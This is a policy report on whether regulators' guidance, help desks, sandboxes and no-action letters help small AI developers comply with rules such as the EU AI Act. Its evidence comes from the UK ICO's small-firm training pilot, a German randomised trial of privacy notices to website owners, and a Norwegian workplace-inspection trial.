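# Regulators' Help for Smaller AI Developers: Do Guidance, Help Desks, Sandboxes and No-Action Letters Improve Compliance?

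## What smaller AI developers must do, and what help regulators offer

Regulators that enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI) also help companies follow them. They publish written guidance, answer questions through help desks, supervise trials of new products in schemes called regulatory sandboxes, and occasionally tell a named company in writing that they do not intend to act against it. Much of this help is aimed at small companies, which seldom employ a lawyer and often cannot tell whether a rule covers them. Regulators hope their advice will help companies comply that would otherwise have failed to. Critics doubt that regulators have enough skilled staff to advise more than a few companies, and some worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense.

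### A hiring tool under the EU's AI Act

A hypothetical company of 15 people sells software for ranking job applicants. It rents access to a language model from a large AI laboratory rather than training one, and adds its own instructions, scoring rules and user interface. Employers in several EU countries use the software to decide whom to interview.

Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. This company is a provider even though it rents the underlying model. The employers are deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their own work. The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk ones, meaning those with a use the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit scoring, or those in a regulated product. *AI Act*, an overview by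 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

Small design choices can move a product in or out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes tools that rank candidates or score their answers as high-risk. Software that schedules interviews, or sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database, is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that only flags discriminatory wording in job adverts is outside the category altogether. Adding a button that picks the top five candidates to an exempt CV database would therefore end its exemption. Leaving the final choice to a human recruiter does not by itself change a tool's classification, according to *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines. A listed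 system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, according to *High-risk AI systems* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The 15-person company is therefore covered. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, another law firm's summary, begins with the company's technical duties: a continuous process for finding and reducing risks, relevant and representative data for training and testing, technical documentation, and automatic logs. The rest are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, an online copy of the provision. Before selling the tool, the company must assess it against the technical requirements, draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark (which a maker uses to declare that a product meets EU rules) and register. Afterwards it must keep the documents and logs, correct faults, and prove conformity if an authority asks and gives reasons. The company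 does the assessment itself, because biometric systems are the only listed use that currently goes to independent assessment bodies.

The company also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures. *Article 17*, the European Commission's official text of that duty, has 13 elements, ranging from a strategy for regulatory compliance, through test procedures and data management, to incident reporting and a chart of who is responsible for what. A provider may scale the system to its size but must still keep "the degree of rigour" that compliance requires. In a firm of 15, the same two or three people will write all 13 parts and then carry them out.

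The company must document some things that it doesn't know but the laboratory that trained the model does. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the model's supplier and the provider must therefore agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. If a firm turns a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a hiring tool, the system's original provider must cooperate with it too, unless that provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be converted to a high-risk use. Such a term can leave a small firm with all of the duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

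The customers have lighter duties. An employer that deploys the tool must follow the instructions, have a competent, trained person oversee it, monitor how it runs, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on those workers. An employer that puts its own name on the tool becomes a provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

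The high-risk duties do not yet apply to hiring tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then nobody can check whether any firm complies with them, so evidence on whether regulators' help works must come mostly from older fields such as data protection and financial technology.

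### Which laws reach small firms

The AI Act applies to firms of any size, but size affects how a firm may comply and how much it can lose. The Act uses two existing size classes. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A small mid-cap is larger than an SME but has fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in revenue, according to Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Firms in both classes may file their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must design. SMEs may also simplify parts of their quality management system, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. This condition can exclude a start-up in which a larger company holds a substantial stake.

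Fines also depend on company size. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME or small mid-cap. If the hiring company turns over €2 million a year, its maximum fine is €60,000. Complying could easily cost more than that, so such a firm probably has more to fear from an order to take the product off the market, or from a customer who refuses to buy without the paperwork.

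By contrast, American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, put their main duties on large developers. In California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, those duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes the hiring company and nearly every start-up. The small firms that have difficulty with AI rules are therefore mostly those that build applications on other people's models, deploy those applications, or fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), along with the few that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and carry separate duties under the AI Act. Older laws also apply to all of these firms. The hiring tool processes applicants' personal data, so EU data protection law already applies to it, whatever the company's size, as does the law against discrimination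 in employment.

### What compliance costs, and why small firms feel it more

There are almost no good figures for the cost of compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis behind the proposal that became the 2026 amendments, gives the most recent official ones but acknowledges that evidence is limited because most of the rules do not yet apply. It estimates that documentation and providing information cost about €8,000 for a single high-risk system. That figure comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which predates the final text of the Act, and it excludes the quality management system, testing and work on data.

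The same 2021 assessment put the maximum cost for all providers of high-risk systems together at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. The 2025 document gives a rough upper estimate of 7,425 companies with high-risk systems. Dividing the cost by that number gives about €13,000 to €67,000 per company per year before verification. This is only an order of magnitude, because the two figures come from different years and methods, and the company count leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff.

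The newer estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests. The European Commission calculated that costs would rise by 34% on average if the duties took effect before there were harmonised standards (official technical specifications that a firm can follow to show that it complies). It based this on a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to comply early. The survey drew 44 responses, and the percentages reported for this question are consistent with as few as 15 answers. The average is 34% only if one counts the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a figure, it would be about 57%.

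Another estimate errs in the opposite direction. The Commission estimated that 1,250 small mid-caps would save €2,000 each from simpler documentation. It assumed that there are 38,000 such firms, that 41% of them use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that a tenth of those developers are covered. Those assumptions give about 520 firms, and one gets the published number only by leaving out the 41%.

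Whatever the true sum, much of it is a fixed cost that a firm pays once per product or per company, however few customers it has. If one employee spends half a year on the 13 elements of quality management, that takes about 3% of annual working time at a company of 15 and 0.03% at a company of 1,500. The larger company probably also employs a lawyer who can say which parts matter, while the smaller one buys legal advice by the hour and has no one on staff who can judge how many hours it needs.

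Uncertainty about the rules also makes compliance harder. When the European Commission asked a panel of SMEs what made the AI Act hard to implement, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied. Another 18% named access to standards, guidance and other tools, and 13% did not know which authority was responsible for them. Only 12% named a lack of resources. Uncertainty also costs money. Although they were already training their staff, just over half of the AI Pact respondents had incurred extra costs because they could not tell what the Act's duty to train staff in AI required.

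These answers come from interested parties. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) says the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, but ACT also has an interest, as a trade association that lobbied for the changes. Still, if the SME panel is even roughly right, small firms most often lack an answer about whether a rule applies to them, and a regulator can give them one without weakening any rule.

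### Four kinds of help

Guidance is a regulator's published explanation of how it reads the law, addressed to everyone and usually not binding. The Commission's page of hiring examples is guidance. The regulator writes it once and any number of firms can read it, though it may not cover a firm's unusual product.

A help desk answers individual firms' questions, usually informally and without binding the regulator. The hiring company could describe its ranking button and ask whether the exception for narrow tasks applies.

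A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, with or without relief from some rules. Under the AI Act, the firm and the authority first agree a plan with aims, conditions and a timetable. When the firm leaves, the authority issues an exit report on what the two sides tested and concluded. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that sandboxes are not deregulated zones, and that participants gain legal certainty and documents that speed up the later conformity assessment. Their position paper supports the Act and describes the design of sandboxes more than their results.

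A no-action letter is a regulator's written statement that it does not intend to take enforcement action against a named firm over the conduct described. The firm gets some safety while it tries something whose legality is in doubt, but learns little about how to comply.

| | Whom it reaches | Does it bind the regulator? | Does it shield against other regulators? | Does it shield against private lawsuits? |
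|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Any firm that reads it | Usually not | No | No, though a court may take note of it |
| Help desk | Firms that ask | Usually not | No | No |
| Sandbox | Selected applicants | Partly: under the AI Act, no fines for a firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith | Under the AI Act, only where the other authority took part in the supervision and gave guidance | No: the firm stays liable for damage to others |
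| No-action letter | One named firm | Only as a statement of intent, which the regulator can usually withdraw | No | No |

Forms of help that give more protection reach fewer firms, and even the most protective covers only part of a small firm's legal exposure. Even if an AI authority tells the hiring company that its documentation is in order, the data protection authority may still object to how the company stores CVs, and a rejected applicant may still sue for discrimination. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring national authorities to consult, "as appropriate", the authorities responsible for other EU law before advising on a system in an area which that law covers.

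### From advice to compliance

Help changes what a firm does only if the firm knows that the law covers it, asks for help or looks for guidance, gets a usable answer in time, and acts on it correctly. Firms drop out at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose a law covers 100 firms, of which 60 know they are covered and 30 ask for help. Twenty get a usable answer in time, 15 act on it, and 12 do so correctly. If the help desk gave all 30 a good and prompt answer and the later rates held, the 12 would become 18. If instead all 100 firms knew they were covered and the other rates held, the 12 would become 20. So a regulator can do more good by telling firms that the law covers them than by running an excellent help desk.

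Good advice can also come too late to help. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. The duties for hiring tools were then still due to start on 2 August, 75 days later. A 15-person company that had waited for the guidelines before redesigning its product would have had little chance of finishing in time if legislators had not postponed the date.

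A regulator's guidance capacity is the number of firms to which it can give a correct, usable and timely answer. Shortages of staff, expertise or legal authority can limit this capacity. Many EU member states told the European Commission that they lacked money and people for AI oversight, in part because they compete with private employers for scarce specialists. The Commission's plans for the EU's central AI Office allowed for 50 additional full-time posts for enforcement and three to run an EU-level sandbox.

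If each of the 7,425 companies in the Commission's rough count asked one question a year, and each answer took an expert two days, the answers would take 14,850 working days, or the full time of about 59 people. That workload may be manageable across 27 countries, but it covers only one answer per company and assumes that the experts exist and that deployers never ask questions. More staff would also not widen an AI regulator's authority, so it still could not settle a question of employment law.

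### Judging whether help works

Agencies that run these schemes publish four kinds of evidence about them, which vary widely in value. The most common is usage counts, such as calls answered, downloads and firms admitted. A scheme that nobody uses has failed, and the counts show that there is demand and how much a regulator can handle, but they don't show what firms did after getting help.

Satisfaction is measured by asking firms whether the help was useful, which can reveal advice that is late or unreadable. But a firm is poorly placed to judge whether an answer was correct, and it may be most pleased with the adviser who required the least of it. A firm's own statement that it now complies is hardly better, since the firm may have misread the rule and has an obvious incentive to say it complies.

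Business results, such as investment raised, time taken to reach the market, or survival, are harder to distort because outsiders can count them. They matter in themselves where a government wants more start-ups, but they are only loosely tied to compliance. The hiring company could raise €5 million because it had taken part in a sandbox, and still sell a tool that marks down women.

The most direct evidence is observed compliance, meaning compliance that somebody has checked rather than what a firm reports about itself. For the hiring tool, an inspector might read the technical documentation or test the system with CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. The CV test is better evidence, because a firm can have its documentation in order and still have a biased product. Such checks cost money, and a regulator that promised friendly advice may hesitate to follow it with an inspection.

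Even observed compliance can mislead if the helped firms already differed from the others. A difference that comes from who applied or was chosen, rather than from the help, is a selection effect. Suppose 100 of 200 firms have a lawyer. Firms with a lawyer comply 80% of the time, firms without one comply 30% of the time, and a sandbox changes neither rate. The sandbox admits 50 firms, 40 of which have a lawyer because a good application takes legal skill.

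| | With a lawyer | Without a lawyer | Compliant | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the sandbox (50 firms) | 40, of which 32 comply | 10, of which 3 comply | 35 | 70% |
| Outside it (150 firms) | 60, of which 48 comply | 90, of which 27 comply | 75 | 50% |

An inspector who visited all 200 would find a gap of 20 percentage points in favour of the scheme, even though it did nothing. The bias can also run the other way. If a help desk draws mainly firms that already suspect they are in trouble, good advice will look useless or even harmful.

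The cleanest remedy is a lottery. When more firms want help than the agency can serve, it chooses among them at random and later inspects both the firms it chose and those it didn't. Without a lottery, a researcher can compare firms that narrowly qualified with firms that narrowly missed, or compare similar firms, such as those with lawyers inside and outside the scheme. In the example, comparing similar firms would reduce the gap to zero, but only because the researcher could observe the one factor that mattered, whether a firm had a lawyer. Researchers usually can't observe a firm's motivation or its founder's conscience.

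## Britain's data protection regulator: training and advice for small firms

Data protection is one of the older fields with evidence on regulators' help. Britain's regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which could fine firms but also answered their questions, published guidance and ran a sandbox. The Information Commission replaced it on 30 September 2026 with the same role and powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from DCMS, the British government's digital and culture department.

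The ICO cannot advise many firms one by one. Its innovation services directly supported 31 organisations in 2024/25, according to the ICO's *Creating up to £233 million of economic value for businesses* (2026), while the UK has about 5.5 million small and medium-sized businesses. An online course can train another firm at little extra cost, and the ICO tried one in 2022.

### The SME Data Essentials pilot

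The ICO's *SME Data Essentials pilot final evaluation* (2023) reports on a free training course for small firms, covering the period from 5 September to 30 November 2022. The course had 11 modules, on subjects such as the lawful use of personal data, security, breaches and transfers abroad, and took under four hours in total. Self-assessment exercises helped participants find gaps in their practice, and they could put questions to a helpline.

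The pilot was open to organisations with fewer than 250 staff, including charities. It excluded any that employed a data protection officer, built their business around data, or carried out extensive profiling with significant effects on people. The hiring-software company described earlier would probably not have qualified. The results therefore come from organisations with simpler problems than many AI developers have.

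To recruit participants, the ICO emailed organisations on its register of data protection fee payers. Most organisations that handle personal data have to pay this fee. The ICO wanted 60 participants and expected about 0.3% of recipients to respond, but 3% applied. This suggests there was demand, although everyone on the register had already dealt with the ICO at least once.

| Stage | Organisations | Share of accounts |
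|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 2,945 | |
| Applied | 88 | |
| Made the shortlist | 77 | |
| Activated an account | 52 | 100% |
| Finished the first module | 39 | 75% |
| Finished the first two modules | 31 | 60% |
| Finished all 11 modules | 13 | 25% |
| Answered the final survey | 27 | 52% |
| Told the survey they had begun to change their practices | 6 | 12% |

The ICO spent £90,060 on outside suppliers, or about £1,700 per account and £6,900 per organisation that finished the course. Much of that went on building the course, so the cost per user would fall if more people used it. The ICO did not track its own staff's time, so the full cost is unknown.

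The headline result was that 26 of 27 respondents (96%) felt more confident in dealing with data protection, though 18 of the 26 felt only "somewhat" more confident. Organisations that finished the course were more likely to answer the survey, with 12 of 13 responding, compared with 15 of the 39 that did not finish. If none of the 25 organisations that did not answer gained any confidence, the rate across all 52 would be 50%.

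The pilot was less likely to reach the organisations that probably needed it most. In technical annexes to the evaluation, the ICO reported that 30 of the 52 participants had agreed at sign-up that they got data protection right, and only three had disagreed. Of the 15 shortlisted organisations that rated their own knowledge as low, six (40%) activated an account, compared with 68% of the whole shortlist. Organisations with 50 to 249 staff were overrepresented, holding 15% of the accounts although they make up only 2% of British SMEs.

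More confidence does not necessarily mean better compliance. Someone who discovers how much they have overlooked may feel less confident and then fix what they missed.

After the course, 20 of the 27 respondents had changed their practices or planned to, and 13 of those 20 attributed the changes completely or largely to the pilot. They listed new policies on how long to keep data, logs for breaches and for software suppliers, and changes to their lawful bases, the legal grounds for handling personal data. An organisation that changes its lawful basis had probably been relying on the wrong one, so the course seems to have helped some participants find errors. One participant had assumed that the module on international transfers was irrelevant, then realised that its software stored data outside the UK. Without the course, that firm would have had no reason to look up guidance on transfers.

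However, only six respondents had started. The survey closed on 16 December 2022, about two weeks after the pilot ended, so it could not show whether the other 14 carried out their plans. Half of the 20 expected the work to take at least ten hours, well over twice the length of the course.

### Six checks and 35 telephone calls

Six advisory checks were the closest the pilot came to observing compliance. ICO staff picked participants with different self-rated levels of knowledge and reviewed each one's data practices in a one-to-one session. Participants found the checks helpful, and staff thought them particularly useful for testing understanding. But the ICO's evaluation does not report how many of the six were following the law, what the others had got wrong, or whether the participants' self-assessments had been accurate. Six cases could not have shown that the course worked, but they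 could have revealed problems, for instance if advisers had kept finding faults that participants had missed in their self-assessments.

The ICO could have run a better test by choosing participants at random. It had 82 eligible applicants for 60 places and chose among them by hand to get a spread of regions and sectors. Random selection, with later checks on both groups, would have given a fair comparison, although with only 22 organisations left out it could have detected only a very large effect.

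The ICO also telephoned 35 organisations that had made the shortlist but completed no modules. Twenty-five did not pick up and two would not or could not answer. Of the other eight, five blamed a lack of time or staff, and others mentioned reasons including ill health and trouble getting into the website. None had lost interest, and four said they would like to take part in future. Participants who dropped out partway gave similar reasons. Eight of the 15 who answered the final survey cited a timing conflict, and those eight came from smaller organisations than the rest.

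The ICO assigned two members of staff to the helpline, which received two calls in the whole pilot. The ICO thought this might be because participants liked the materials. It had more capacity than these firms used, and the firms were short of time.

### Fear of the regulator

Everyone in the pilot had volunteered to deal with the ICO, so the pilot could not show much about firms that avoid the regulator. The best available evidence on those firms is *UKBDS 2024 Potentially high-risk data processing qualitative research findings* (2025), which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from the research company Ipsos. Ipsos interviewed ten businesses in February 2024, after they had taken part in the UK Business Data Survey.

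Some of the smaller businesses were nervous about contacting the ICO directly because they feared it would find them in breach of the rules and they would face consequences. A few preferred informal forums, where they felt they could ask a question without risking an audit. The owner of a small recruitment business thought of the ICO as somewhere to report a breach, and relied on a trade body's newsletter for guidance.

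Only four of the ten businesses interviewed had fewer than 50 staff, so at most four small firms reported this fear, and the interviews cannot show how common it is. Firms also have other reasons for not contacting the ICO. In the survey, only 58% of businesses had heard of the ICO and knew what it was, and the rest are unlikely to have stayed away out of fear.

The interviews offer only thin evidence that the ICO's guidance is unsuitable for small firms. Specialists in data protection were generally positive about the guidance, while smaller businesses were less likely to have read it in detail. They had other priorities and often did not realise that they were doing anything risky. Several businesses realised during the interview that the cookies on their websites might count as high-risk tracking. *Phase 1 evaluation of the implementation of IDTAs*, which examined the contracts that British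 firms use to send personal data abroad, likewise found that the small and medium-sized businesses interviewed rarely used guidance. Businesses wanted short guidance for their own sector and size, sent to them so that they did not have to search for it, and more guidance about AI.

The fear is reasonable because a firm must describe what it is doing to get a useful answer, and if that turns out to be unlawful, it has given evidence to the body that can punish it. Suppose a founder thinks the regulator has a 1% chance of finding a breach if the firm keeps quiet and a 10% chance if it asks for advice, and that discovery would cost £20,000. Asking then adds £1,800 to the firm's expected costs, whereas it would add nothing for a firm that already complies. The firms with the most to gain from advice therefore have the most reason to avoid it. This is true even if the regulator has never punished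 anyone for asking, because founders act on their own estimate of the risk. Some South Korean start-ups have been similarly reluctant to submit documents to an AI help desk.

A regulator can lower that guess by promising that advisers will not pass on what they hear, and by making the promise credible with a separate advice team whose records enforcement staff cannot search. The pilot's terms contained no such promise. The ICO's *SME Data Essentials terms and conditions* required participants to complete their self-assessments accurately, fix any gaps, and accept a check-up if selected, but did not say whether enforcement staff could see the results.

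Any promise of confidentiality, though, needs an exception for serious harm, because the regulator can't decently do nothing if an adviser learns that a firm is exposing thousands of medical records. A firm that doesn't know how serious its problem is may therefore still stay away. Separate teams also cost more, which matters when specialists are scarce, and an investigator may reject the reading of the law that a firm got from the advisers. Letting firms ask questions anonymously avoids some of these problems, but the adviser can't then inspect their documents. Trade bodies can also pass on questions without naming the firm, and some of the firms Ipsos interviewed already went to theirs first.

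### The £233 million estimate

The ICO's most prominent figure for the value of its help came in January 2026, when it announced that its support was helping organisations gain cost savings and growth opportunities worth up to about £233 million over five years. It listed services including the helpline, digital tools, innovation advice, cybersecurity work and certification schemes, but did not break the total down by service in the announcement.

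In *Enabling businesses in the UK economy* (2024), the ICO valued each of several activities, forecast that value over five years and added up the results to reach about £140 million.

| Activity | Value in the first year | Value over five years |
|---|---|---|
| International data transfers | No figure available | £60,000,000 |
| Guidance on direct marketing | £300,000 | £36,000,000 |
| Cybersecurity work | £720,000 | £34,160,000 |
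| Certification | £1,090,000 | £9,220,000 |
| Business advice service | £108,000 | £540,000 |

Only £2.2 million of the total had materialised in the first year. The largest item, international transfers, had no first-year figure. At their first-year rate, the other four activities would have produced about £11 million in five years, but the ICO forecast about £80 million for them. The forecast for marketing guidance was 120 times its first-year value. The advice service, the help a small firm is most likely to use when it has a question, accounted for 0.4% of the total.

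The ICO later stated the newer figure more firmly. Eight days after the announcement, the ICO (2026) wrote to the prime minister and two other ministers that it had "generated around £233 million", dropping the "up to". The ICO's *A year in review*, part of its annual report for 2025/26, also describes the value as already generated.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not measure compliance. A free tool that writes a privacy notice saves a firm the same legal fee whether or not the notice is accurate. Good advice can also raise a firm's measured costs by revealing a duty it had been neglecting. In the pilot, four of the seven respondents that had been paying for outside advice planned to buy less of it, which would count as a saving. Six that had never paid for advice were considering it, often because they now understood their responsibilities better, and this may be a greater success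 for compliance than the savings.

### The wider platform

In January 2025 the ICO (2025) promised a full version of the training during 2025/26, with a target of saving businesses £9.1 million over three years. It later hired a software company for £355,962 to build the platform and support it over two years, according to the award notice on Contracts Finder (2026), the government's procurement site. The aim stated in the notice is to improve compliance. By January 2026 the launch date had moved to spring.

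The platform was open by 12 August 2026, when the ICO's *Boost your business fitness* (2026) advertised it under a new name, Data Protection Essentials. It is free, and people work through it at their own pace, which may help those who ran out of time in the pilot. Anyone who finishes the training gets a digital certificate. An organisation that also completes a short self-assessment gets its own certificate and may join a public register.

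The ICO offers these rewards because the pilot had a low completion rate. All 27 survey respondents had said they would benefit at least a little from a badge, often because it would reassure customers. But the ICO's evaluators had warned that people might think a badge meant the regulator had checked the organisation and found it compliant. The ICO's *Data Protection Essentials public register* therefore carries a notice that a listing is neither an endorsement nor confirmation of compliance, though a customer who sees only the certificate may not read it. The regulator could visit a random sample of the organisations on the register to find out how often their self-assessments were right.

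## A randomised trial of privacy notices to German website owners

The ICO's pilot trained only organisations that had volunteered, and it had no comparison group. A 2019 experiment in Germany, which Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) report in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, avoided both problems. Researchers scanned websites for a breach of data protection law, wrote to owners who had never asked for advice, and did not contact a randomly chosen control group. Within two months, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

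### The fault and the notices

The fault was a setting left off in Google Analytics, a tool that shows site owners how people use their sites. By default, the tool stored each visitor's full IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. With the setting on, Google cut off the end of the address before storing it. Germany's data protection authorities held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required the setting, and a court in Dresden had ruled the same way in January 2019. The researchers found the fault on 12.7% of about 1.3 million German sites.

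They chose this fault because a program could detect it reliably from outside and an owner could easily correct it. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Quantifying Mechanisms behind Cookie Consent (Non-)Compliance*, Soldner (2023) estimates that the repair takes between five minutes and an hour.

The team collected contact details by hand from the legal notice that nearly every German site must carry. After it left out public bodies, which do not face GDPR fines, 4,594 owners remained. The team randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of 18 versions of the privacy notice, which combined two media, three senders and three framings. The privacy notice came by letter or email, from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a law group at another university. In it, the team described the fault as a privacy problem, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach that could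 bring a fine of up to 4% of turnover.

Every notice linked to CheckGA, a free online tool that the team ran without revealing its connection to the notices. Owners could use it to test their sites and read how to fix the problem. Owners who had not acted after about a month got a reminder.

| Group | Fixed before the reminder | Fixed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| All notices | 41.2% | 56.6% |
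| Email | 33.7% | 49.1% |
| Letter | 44.4% | 60.3% |
| From computer scientists | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| From a private citizen | 40.1% | 56.1% |
| From a law group | 45.0% | 59.7% |
| Privacy problem | 30.4% | 45.3% |
| Breach of the GDPR | 43.4% | 58.1% |
| Breach of the GDPR, with fines | 49.9% | 66.3% |
| Worst version (email, computer scientists, privacy) | 18.0% | 33.9% |
| Best version (letter, law group, fines) | 60.6% | 76.3% |

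By mistake, all the law group's reminder letters mentioned fines, so the first column gives the cleaner comparison of senders, media and framings. The mistake did not affect the best version, which was meant to mention fines, or the worst, which went out by email. With 18 versions, though, part of the best one's lead is probably luck.

### Why the comparison is fair

Random assignment removes the selection effect because it spreads the owners who would have fixed the fault anyway roughly evenly across the groups. The groups still differ by chance, but with 585 owners in the control group and 3,954 in the others, chance cannot plausibly produce a gap of 47 percentage points, so the notices caused nearly all of it.

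The trial also observed compliance directly. A program visited every site four times a day and counted a fault as fixed only after five readings in a row agreed. Owners did not know they were in a study until the end. When the team scanned the sites again seven months later, only 78 of the 2,224 that had become compliant (3.5%) had the fault again.

However, the program checked only one setting, so a site could pass and still break the law, for example by placing analytics cookies before the visitor had agreed to them. Maass and colleagues also acknowledge that the setting does little for privacy in practice, and that they chose it because it was easy to verify.

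### What made owners act

Many owners had not known that their site lacked the setting. Even the least effective notice, an email from computer scientists that did not mention the law, raised compliance by 25 percentage points compared with no notice. In a survey after the experiment, only 12.7% of respondents said they had known that the setting was missing, and 19.5% had not known that their site used Google Analytics. Of the owners who complied, 36% did so by removing Google Analytics.

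Before the reminder, mentioning the GDPR raised the share of owners who fixed the fault by 13 percentage points, and mentioning fines added another 6.5. The share was about six points higher for notices from the law group than for those from the computer scientists, and about 11 points higher for letters than for emails.

Trust explains little of this. Survey respondents trusted the private citizen's notices least, yet owners acted on them about as often as on the others. Maass and colleagues suggest that owners considered whether the sender might cause them trouble. In Germany a competitor can send a formal warning about a breach and charge the recipient for it, so even a stranger's notice could look like the start of a legal dispute. None of the senders could impose a fine, but the notices cited a law that others enforced.

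The effects of the precise diagnosis and the checking tool are harder to judge, because every notice included both. Of the owners who complied, 67.6% had used CheckGA, but owners who already meant to fix the fault had more reason to use it. An earlier trial by Çetin and colleagues, on a security fault, found that offering a tool made no significant difference. CheckGA did give owners a definite answer, and half of the sites that became compliant after a scan did so within about two hours of their first scan.

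The notices were cheap to post, at about €5,000 in total, or less than €4 for each additional owner who fixed the fault after a letter. This excludes the time spent finding addresses and answering replies. 764 recipients got in touch, and 204, about 5% of those notified, asked for help with the repair. At that rate, notices to the 7,425 companies in the European Commission's rough count of firms with high-risk AI systems would produce about 380 requests for help, which would take much longer to answer than the website owners' questions.

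A notice also spares the owner from having to admit a fault, because the sender already knows about it. Fear of making such an admission kept some small British businesses from calling the ICO.

### Trials with harder duties

Notices had almost no effect in a later and much larger trial. *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, by Utz, Michels and colleagues, describes a campaign in late 2021 that covered more than 115,000 websites with privacy faults, such as a missing privacy policy or tracking cookies set without consent. A week after the emails went out, the notified sites were at most 1.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to have fixed a given privacy fault. Warnings about fines made no significant difference.

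These duties take more work than changing a setting does, but the extra work cannot be the main reason for the poor result. The same campaign included notices about a security fault that is usually quick to fix, a folder of program code left open to the public, and those notices also raised the repair rate by less than two points.

Most owners probably never read the message. The team used addresses that a program had found or guessed, and mail servers accepted at least one email for only 55.5% of the sites. Recipients opened fewer than 5% of the personal reports linked in the emails. In the German trial, by contrast, nearly half of the notified owners used the checking tool.

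Owners who answered a survey were less likely to plan changes when the duty was harder. Of those with the security fault, 91% planned to make changes, compared with 65% of those with a privacy fault. A fifth of the owners with a privacy fault thought the GDPR did not apply to them, in some cases because they did not realise that an IP address counts as personal data. Others could not tell which cookie had caused the problem. Soldner tested a report, an audit tool and the two together on more than 3,000 sites with cookie faults, and saw no improvement after two weeks, though the experiment was still running.

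Developers also struggled to meet a complex duty when they had personal advice. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks on a health app. Deleting a user's account lawfully, for instance, also required removing the user's data from the backups. Ten developers were told nothing about privacy, ten were told to comply with privacy law, and ten were told to comply and could chat with a privacy expert. Out of 30 solutions per group, the paper counts three, six and eight privacy-compliant attempts respectively. It also counts 79 of the 90 solutions as non-compliant, which leaves 11 compliant solutions rather than 17, so some of those attempts presumably fell short.

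With ten people in each group, the study was too small to show whether the expert helped, but it suggests why help can go unused. Only four of the ten developers with access to the expert asked whether their solution complied, and developers often feared being a nuisance. The same fear may explain why the ICO's helpline received only two calls in three months.

The closest parallel to the AI Act's duties comes from workplace safety in Norway, where employers must identify hazards, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. The regulator, the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority, took part in a trial in 96 municipalities. Their home-care services were public bodies, but each was about the size of a small firm, with between 20 and 100 care workers. Researchers randomly assigned each municipality to an inspection, a guidance workshop or neither. In the half-day workshops, managers and staff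 presented problems from their own workplace, and two of the authority's inspectors advised them on the law.

In *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*, Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022) asked managers afterwards whether they had improved working conditions or would do so soon.

| | Inspection | Workshop | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
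| Managers who answered | 36 | 36 | 52 |
| Had taken or planned any measure | 97% | 78% | 81% |
| Had carried out or planned a risk assessment | 75% | 53% | 38% |

Participants rated the workshops almost as useful as the inspections, at 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5. But managers who had attended a workshop were no more likely to report taking or planning measures than managers who had received nothing. They reported more risk assessments, but there were so few managers that the difference could easily be due to chance. Inspections worked better, probably because they had consequences. Inspectors found breaches in 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited and issued orders in all 28.

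Managers reported all of these outcomes themselves, and a manager who has just received an order has good reason to report progress. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) followed employees in the same trial and found no significant effect of either inspections or workshops on health or sick leave, although the pandemic and a high drop-out rate weaken that result. Research on inspections elsewhere is also mixed. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* pools five studies and estimates that inspections cut the risk of non-compliance by about a third, but the studies differ widely and the margin of error just includes no effect.

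### How far this carries to AI rules

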